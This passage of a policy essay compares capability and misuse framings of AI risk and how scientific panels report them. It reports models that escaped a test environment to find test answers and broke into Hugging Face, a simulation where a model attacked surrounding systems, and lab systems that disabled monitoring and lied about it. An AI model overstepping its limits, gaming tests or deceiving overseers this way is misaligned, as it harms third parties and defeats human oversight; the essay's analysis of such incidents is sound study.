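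Other results suggest modest help. People with language models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that a model would make success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. But they did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and the plausible range, 0.74 to 2.62, includes no effect and some hindrance.

A second factual question is how much the choice of models affected the result. The participants used systems such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, with GPT-5 for the last two weeks. Another trial could test the prediction that the models of 2026 would help more.

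The participants also weren't experts. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, and Hong and colleagues think that trained scientists would be better at noticing these errors. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful source. Researchers could also find out whether a trained biologist would gain more from the models than a student would.

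One trial result complicates the misuse side's account. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a model's information would not solve the hard parts of making a bioweapon, among which they listed growing cells without killing them. In the trial, 55 per cent of the internet group managed this, compared with 69 per cent of those with language models. The difference was close to statistical significance overall, and significant among people who attended nearly every session. The task was therefore easier than expected, and models seemed to help with it more than with any other.

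Even with better data on all these points, the two readers would still be asking different questions. One wants to know what an ordinary customer could do with the product on sale, so the test should keep the company's safeguards on. The other wants to know the worst that the model could make possible, so the test should turn the safeguards off and use experts with the best available tools. The trial by Hong and colleagues fully matched neither test, because it used models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, but gave them to beginners. They warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. They also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

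The readers may also differ over which number matters. Someone interested in the effect of AI will compare the completion rates for the core tasks, which were 5.2 per cent with a language model and 6.6 per cent without one. Someone who fears a single success may care more that nine of the 153 beginners completed those tasks at all. Five of those nine had no language model, which is a reason to control laboratory materials whatever happens to AI.

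### Rules that combine the two

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI classed Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level, and announced that it would release the model anyway. The framework sets two conditions for Critical, neither of which refers to a user's intentions. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

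The rules for release do depend on users. At first, only a small group of testers would have access to Astra for advanced security work, and OpenAI planned to include more defenders later. The ordinary version would refuse more requests, and a wider range of them from accounts the company thought risky. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round its rules, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests, compared with 59 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

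In November the company went further and released a model built to find and exploit security flaws, but only to vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The ability that makes the model attractive to security firms is the same one that calls for caution when strangers have it.

This arrangement first uses the capability test to determine how much protection a model needs, then uses the misuse analysis to determine who gets which functions. The two framings still conflict. OpenAI admits that the safeguards will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work by defenders. People may disagree about how many interruptions are acceptable, partly because they disagree about the fact of how much harm the interruptions prevent, and partly because they weigh defenders' lost time differently against the risk to others.

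The European Union's AI Act instead uses both framings. One set of duties applies to developers of general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the developer must then test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. This threshold uses computation as a rough stand-in for capability. AI Snake Oil had complained that policymakers chose such thresholds "rather arbitrarily". The European Commission can also consider how many people use a model, so even this part of the law does not depend only on capability.

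The other set of duties depends on what people use a system for. A system that ranks job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness usually counts as high-risk, however simple it is. Its supplier has to manage the risks and make human oversight possible, and the employer or bank that uses it has duties too. A very large model that only suggests recipes would come under only the first set. A small program that sorts job applications would come under only the second, and a large model that sorts them would come under both.

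As with the incompletely theorised agreements in the previous section, neither arrangement required the two camps to settle which framing is right. They only had to agree that model evaluations and rules about model use can both be worth having.

### When nobody misuses the model

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident at first looked like misuse. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, described an unknown attacker with an autonomous AI system. The company did not know which model was used, but it noted that no usage policy bound the attacker, and it informed law enforcement.

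Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had attacked Hugging Face. The company had been testing their hacking ability, with their tendency to refuse such work reduced. The models left the test environment to look for the answers to the test, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI called the incident unprecedented and wrote that its main lesson was that "model security and safety must keep pace with rapidly advancing capabilities".

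The descriptions kept changing. Fortune (2026) reported that a Hugging Face employee who had worked on the company's later analysis said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". In late August OpenAI published a technical report. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company now concluded that it was a failure of alignment as much as security, and that the behaviour had first appeared in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stressed that OpenAI had missed several warnings or failed to act on them.

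The first of these changes was a correction. Hugging Face had assumed a malicious attacker, but the attack turned out to come from another company's test. The later changes mix new facts with a choice of what to emphasise, and outsiders chose differently again. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026), a legal scholar's commentary, distinguishes three accounts. The table gives each account's explanation and a response that goes with it.

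| Who gives the account | Why did it happen? | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts, including Hugging Face's chief executive | The models are remarkably good | Companies work together, and defenders get wide access to AI |
| Groups worried about existential risk | The models are remarkably good, which is the danger | An international ban on developing superintelligence |
| Many security specialists | OpenAI contained its models badly | Outside audits, duties to report incidents, and liability for harm to others |

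Klonick prefers the third account, arguing that "someone left the door open". She thinks stories about unstoppable machines lead politicians towards the wrong laws, such as a bill in the US Congress to ensure companies can shut down their models. But OpenAI says the environment had no direct internet access and the models found a previously unknown way out. Investigators would need to determine how well OpenAI had guarded the environment. The missed warnings support Klonick's view of the company, but they do not show that the models were less capable than OpenAI claimed.

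The accounts can also all be true. A less able model could not have escaped its environment, a better-guarded environment might have contained this one, and a model that kept to its task would not have tried to escape. People who agree on all this may still name different causes of the intrusion, depending on what they think should change. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends much the same precautions whether the intruder is a person or a machine.

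The incident does not fit the capability framing well, because a model may be able to do something without tending to do it. OpenAI later built a simulation in which models faced very hard hacking tasks and could attack the surrounding systems instead. With its safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in July, tried to do so in 56 per cent of tests. Astra, which is better at hacking, never did. Astra would therefore rank as the more dangerous of the two by ability but not by this test. But a company's test of its own models in one simulated setting cannot show how they will behave elsewhere.

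The intrusion does not fit the misuse framing well either, since no user had a harmful purpose. The framing can include the security specialists' complaint if OpenAI counts as the user and the test environment as part of the conditions of use. But rules such as vetting customers would not have stopped the intrusion, because no customer was involved. Klonick adds that most AI regulation does not cover what companies do with models internally.

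OpenAI now lists two separate ways a model like Astra could cause serious harm: malicious people may use it, or it may take unauthorised actions itself. The second needs its own evidence about how models behave when a task goes badly, and its own safeguards, such as monitoring that can stop an agent mid-task. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company was also rewriting its framework by August, and its new monitoring added about 20 per cent to computing costs.

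The two pathways can also overlap. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) quotes Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, who found the July incident troubling but was more worried that criminals would soon deploy such groups of agents on purpose. The essay compares it to a runaway student experiment that disabled about a tenth of the internet in 1988. That accident prompted the United States to set up an emergency response team before many deliberate attacks had occurred.

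### Is this split easier to deal with?

Much of the dispute is about facts that researchers can investigate fairly soon, such as how much a given model helps a given kind of person, how often safeguards fail or block honest work, and whether a model stays within its instructions. The forecasters who argued over existential risk found no question whose answer would bring them much closer together by 2030. Hong and colleagues' trial took eight weeks, and researchers could repeat it with more people and newer models.

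The remaining difference of frame is whether to judge a model by the worst it could do or by what it adds in practice, and what to compare it with. This difference matters less than the equivalent one over existential risk, because a regulator can often both test a model and vet its users. The two camps also tend to fear the same outcomes, such as an epidemic or a crippled hospital network, so they have less to argue about once they agree on a measure's likely effect.

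Open models are the hardest case. OpenAI can restrict Astra because it runs the model on its own computers, but a developer that published the weights of an equally capable model could not choose its users or take it back. Someone who holds the capability framing would want to stop the release, while someone who holds the misuse framing might prefer to strengthen defences elsewhere. The developer would have to choose whether to publish the weights or withhold them.

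A ban on open models could hinder defenders. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the July intrusion with commercial models, they were blocked by safeguards that could not distinguish defenders from attackers, so they used an open model on the company's own machines. A government deciding whether to allow the next such model would need to know how much it would help attackers, how much it would help defenders, and how long it would take others to publish something similar. It would also have to decide how much risk to accept from a release that nobody can reverse.

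## How should a scientific assessment of AI report differences of frame?

Governments facing decisions like this one often turn to scientific assessments, in which a panel of experts reviews the research on a subject and explains how far officials can rely on it. These panels have well-tested ways to report that evidence is thin or that experts dispute it, but much less practice at reporting that experts are answering different questions.

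### How the climate panel expresses doubt

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has the best-known system. Under its 2010 guidance, authors rate the evidence for each main finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement among scientists as low, medium or high. They use these two ratings to judge how much confidence to express in the finding, on a five-step scale from very low to very high. If they can also give a probability, they use a second scale, on which "likely" means a chance of at least 66 per cent and "very likely" at least 90 per cent.

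This works well for questions like how far the sea will rise by 2100 if emissions follow a certain path, because everyone has the same quantity in mind. Suppose instead that a panel asks 20 experts whether AI poses a serious risk to society. Ten of them study software that screens job applicants, and they say yes because they have measured discrimination. The other ten say no because they take "serious risk" to mean human extinction, which they think is very unlikely. The panel counts ten answers on each side and reports low agreement. A minister will conclude that the science is unsettled and that more research may help, although the experts may not disagree about any facts.

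The scale can also show agreement that isn't there. All 20 experts might endorse the statement that AI systems should be aligned with human values, even though half take it to mean that a system should obey its developers and half take it to mean that a system should treat the people it affects fairly.

The IPCC's guidance warns authors about framing, but only in the psychologists' sense, where the wording of a fact changes how people react to it. Its example is that a 10 per cent chance of dying sounds worse than a 90 per cent chance of surviving.

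The IPCC has found a partial answer in another part of its work. Governments promised in a 1992 treaty to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate, and how much warming is dangerous depends partly on what people value. Since 2001 the IPCC has therefore set out five "reasons for concern", which now cover threatened ecosystems and ways of life, extreme weather, the unequal spread of harm, total damage worldwide, and large abrupt changes such as the collapse of an ice sheet. It assesses how each risk grows as temperatures rise, so readers can decide which matters most.

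### The International AI Safety Report

After the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, governments set up a similar assessment for AI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published its second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in February, with guidance from more than 100 experts. The report does not recommend specific policies.

The writers sort risks by how the harm comes about. Malicious use covers fake content, manipulation, cyberattacks and weapons. Malfunctions cover unreliable systems and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Systemic risks come from widespread use and include effects on jobs and on people's autonomy. The writers separate facts from priorities most clearly at the start of the chapter on risks, where they warn that including a risk does not imply that it is "likely,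 severe, or requires policy action".

Their selection of risks still partly reflects their priorities. The 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks", meaning those at the frontier of AI capabilities, and a footnote explains that the previous edition also dealt with bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. Bengio and colleagues say openly that they chose this scope because they think analysis is most useful where scientific understanding is least developed, and because they expect other bodies to cover the broader concerns. But this assumes that policymakers mainly lack knowledge. Someone who works on discrimination might reply that researchers have documented it well and that too few people act on the evidence.

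The categories can also contain a frame. The 2025 edition listed bias among the malfunctions, which treats it as a fault in the product. Many ethics researchers would attribute much of the problem to the institution that uses the product. For example, if a company has long preferred to hire men, a system that copies its past choices is working as the company might expect.

The writers also define "misalignment" in two ways without saying that the definitions differ. They first define it as behaviour that conflicts with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, "depending on the context". In a box on how misalignment arises, they mention only a conflict with the developers' intentions. A system that helps its developer spy on the public would be misaligned under the first definition, at least from the public's point of view, but not under the second.

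Bengio and colleagues report some disagreements well. They cite a pilot study on whether AI could soon compress six years of AI progress into two. Experts in AI forecasting gave this a median probability of 20 per cent, and superforecasters gave it 8 per cent. Both groups answered the same question, so a reader can see how far apart they are. Bengio and colleagues also trace much of the disagreement among economists about jobs to whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people and whether new kinds of work will appear, so a reader knows what evidence to look for.

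Their summary of opinion on loss of control is less clear. They write that some experts consider such scenarios "implausible", while others think them "sufficiently likely that they merit attention due to their high potential severity". The first view is an estimate of probability, while the second combines an estimate with a judgement about how probable a scenario must be to warrant concern. Someone who put the chance at one in a thousand could accept both, and many sceptics in the 2023 forecasting experiment were in roughly this position.

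The writers then attribute the disagreement to different views of "future AI capabilities, behavioural propensities, and deployment trajectories", all of which are empirical matters. These differences probably do explain much of it, as the study of podcast guests suggested. But the explanation leaves out people who think humans are already losing control by relying on AI for important decisions. In a footnote, the writers call this "passive" loss of control, distinguish it from the "active" kind that the section covers, and point to a partial discussion elsewhere. They therefore treat a rival description of the problem as a matter of scope.

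People with other views did take part. The writing group included Sayash Kapoor and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who has argued that existential risk can accumulate from smaller harms. Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser. The writers acknowledge that contributors "differ on some points", but readers cannot tell which points or who holds which view.

### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve until February 2029, according to Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington. Bengio co-chairs it with the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel released its *Preliminary Report* (2026) on 1 July and plans a fuller one for 2027, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*.

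The panel covers much more than the Bletchley assessment. It discusses discrimination, surveillance, child safety and neglected languages as well as loss of control, so it includes concerns from both sides of the dispute over present harms and existential risk. But it says little about how those concerns compare or connect. It says it concentrates on "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks, without explaining how it decided what was pressing.

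The panel's mandate is to "document international scientific consensus and disagreements" while staying "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". It seems to have put consensus first. Ressa told reporters that the panel required broad scientific consensus before including a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). This requirement keeps out weak claims but may also exclude a frame that only some members share.

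The panel describes its analysis as balanced, meaning "without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism". This is a sensible rule for weighing evidence, but it only addresses how optimistic or pessimistic the analysis is. A critic of police surveillance and a researcher who fears extinction may be equally pessimistic and still want the panel to look at different things.

The report's best account of a disagreement is in a footnote about the economy, and few of its other disputes are explained as precisely. In a large forecasting exercise, economists gave a median forecast of 1.2 per cent a year for productivity growth in the United States around 2030, or 1.9 to 2.0 per cent if AI advances rapidly. Most of their disagreement remained when they considered the same scenario for AI progress. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI therefore concludes that they differ mainly over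 how labour markets will absorb AI, and much less over how fast it will advance.

By contrast, the panel contradicts itself on elections. It says in its overview that there are "documented cases" of deepfakes heavily influencing elections, but reports in a later box that some experts see AI-enabled interference in recent examples while others contest that description. The panel does not say whether these experts disagree about what happened, how it affected voters or what counts as interference.

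The panel's press release acknowledged that governments face conflicting "perspectives" as well as conflicting evidence, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Yet the seven evidence gaps that the panel lists, from productivity to supply chains, are all things that more research or better measurement might reveal. Where a choice of frame matters, the panel sometimes makes the choice itself and presents it as a finding:

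| Passage | Section | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic AI is "a step change that demands action" | 2.6 | The risks of waiting outweigh those of acting too soon |
| Effects on work are "best framed around tasks, new work creation and job quality" | 3.3 | How work changes is a better starting point than who loses it |
| "The most urgent governance shift required is from content moderation to system architecture" | 3.5 | Design matters more than individual posts, and this change should come before others |
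| "The unit of evaluation must be the deployed system" | 3.7 | A test of the model alone is the wrong test |

Each of these may be good advice, and the panel does not always keep to one frame. In the section on the economy, it also says the main unresolved question is who captures the gains from AI. But in the last of these passages, the panel takes a side in the dispute over capability and misuse, against people who test a model on its own to find the worst it could do.

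Elsewhere the panel says that it leaves out military uses of AI because the General Assembly's resolution excludes them. It could have stated its choice of frame just as briefly, by writing that it assesses deployed systems and that others prefer to test models separately.

Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, praised the panel in a UN statement for putting the unequal effects of AI into "a shared scientific language". A shared language will help governments compare findings, but it could also make people slower to notice when they use the same word for different things, as they do with "alignment".

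### What the biodiversity panel did

IPBES, which assesses biodiversity research for governments, went further in its 2022 assessment of the values of nature. It treated the existence of several frames as something to investigate and report. The assessment's 82 expert authors drew on more than 13,000 sources.

They described four broad ways in which people relate to nature. Someone who lives *from* a river values it for fish or irrigation. Someone who lives *with* it thinks the fish should thrive whether or not people need them. People who live *in* nature see the river as part of the place they belong to, and people who live *as* nature see it as part of themselves. One person can hold several of these views. They also distinguished instrumental values (nature as a means to something else), intrinsic values (nature for its own sake) and relational values (people's relationships with nature,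 and with each other through it). They then reviewed more than 50 valuation methods and explained which kinds of value each could detect.

IPBES has its own confidence terms, which run from "well established" to "inconclusive" and depend on evidence and agreement. It applied them to claims about values, such as the claim that policymakers favour a narrow set of values, but did not rate the values themselves. Assessors can therefore report high confidence that people frame a problem in several ways without saying how confident they are in each frame.

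The assessment drew on ideas that scholars already disputed. Some philosophers objected that relational values are not a separate type, because they can look instrumental or intrinsic when examined closely. This resembles the complaint that ambiguity is not a third kind of uncertainty. Besides describing values, the assessment concluded that political and economic decisions give too much weight to short-term profit and market values, and it recommended ways to change this. Many readers will agree, but a finance ministry could fairly say that the assessment presented several frames and then argued against the one the ministry uses. An official also can't use a list of values to decide what to do when two of them conflict.

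### One sentence in three parts

An AI assessment could borrow the method without the recommendations. For a disputed finding, it could report what is known, what is uncertain and which questions different groups are asking. The sentence by Bengio and colleagues on whether loss of control is implausible or merits attention might then become:

- **Known:** In laboratory tests, some AI systems have disabled simulated monitoring and made false statements about it. As of December 2025, systems could not work alone for long enough, or copy themselves reliably enough, to escape human control for good.
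- **Uncertain:** Researchers do not know whether future systems will gain the necessary abilities, whether they will tend to use them against people's wishes, or how much access people will give them. In a 2023 exercise, two groups gave median chances of 0.12 and 20 per cent that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.
- **Different questions:** Some people ask how likely it is that a system will escape control. Some ask how small that chance must be before society can ignore it. Others ask who controls AI now, and whether people are already giving up control by depending on it.

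The second question in the last part is largely about values, and the third describes the problem differently.

In this version, new evidence changes only the parts it bears on. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, for example, would change the first part and perhaps the second, but the third could stay as it is. This version is several times as long as the original, so authors could reserve it for the main disputed findings where groups really are asking different questions.

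### What could go wrong

Critics will say that listing several frames encourages false balance, presenting two positions as equally strong when the evidence favours one. In *Balance as bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined articles on global warming in four leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002. In about 53 per cent of them, reporters gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to the warming and the view that natural changes alone explained it. Readers could easily have thought that scientists were evenly divided.

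The three-part format offers some protection, because factual claims belong in the first two parts, where the authors can rate each of them. "AI hiring tools never discriminate" could not enter the third part as a frame. But a question can assume something false, as in "How can we stop safety rules from destroying the AI industry?" The authors would have to remove or test such assumptions. Even then, some readers will take a list of three questions to mean that each has equal support. The authors could report how many people they found asking each question, though popularity does not make a frame better.

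Politicians might also use reported differences of frame as an excuse for delay. According to The National, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, summed up his message to governments on the panel's report as "Do not wait". A minister who prefers to wait could answer that even the experts cannot agree on the question. This would be a poor argument, because waiting may bring missing evidence, but no study will make people ask the same question. Authors can also point out measures that make sense under several frames, such as requiring companies to report serious incidents.

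That reply is weaker where the right measure depends on the frame, as it may when a developer wants to publish the weights of a very capable model. Reporting the difference honestly would then give the minister good reason to hesitate. Hiding it might speed up the decision, but officials would be choosing between frames without knowing it.

Some governments may object that a scientific panel should not discuss values. The best answer is that the panel would be describing which questions people ask, which social scientists can study like any other subject. The UN panel already has a mandate to document disagreements, and explaining why testers differ would be less prescriptive than declaring how they "must" evaluate AI, as it does now. The Bletchley assessment has full discretion over its content, so it could adopt the format without asking anyone.

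This answers the objection in principle, but governments may still resist. In 2014 they removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income from an IPCC summary, although the figures stayed in the longer report. Some governments could object without disputing the numbers, because the grouping drew attention to which countries were responsible and they did not want the summary to do that. A panel whose summary needs governments' approval could lose the third part of its findings in the same way.

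The hardest objection is that the panel would have to choose whose frames to include. It cannot list them all, and every way of choosing raises the problems of validity and power that water researchers met. A panel could publish its selection rules, interview people outside research, invite comments on a draft and print dissenting statements. Outsiders could then see whom it had consulted and argue that it had missed someone.

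Reviewing published research, interviewing people and inviting comments on a draft would not make the choice of frame neutral. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI observes that evidence on the effects of AI comes mainly from rich, English-language settings, and cites a UN estimate that 118 countries take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. A review of published research would therefore miss many of the people whose view of the problem differs most from the panel's. Interviews would reach some of them, but the panel would still decide whom to interview, and people who don't know about the panel won't comment on its draft.
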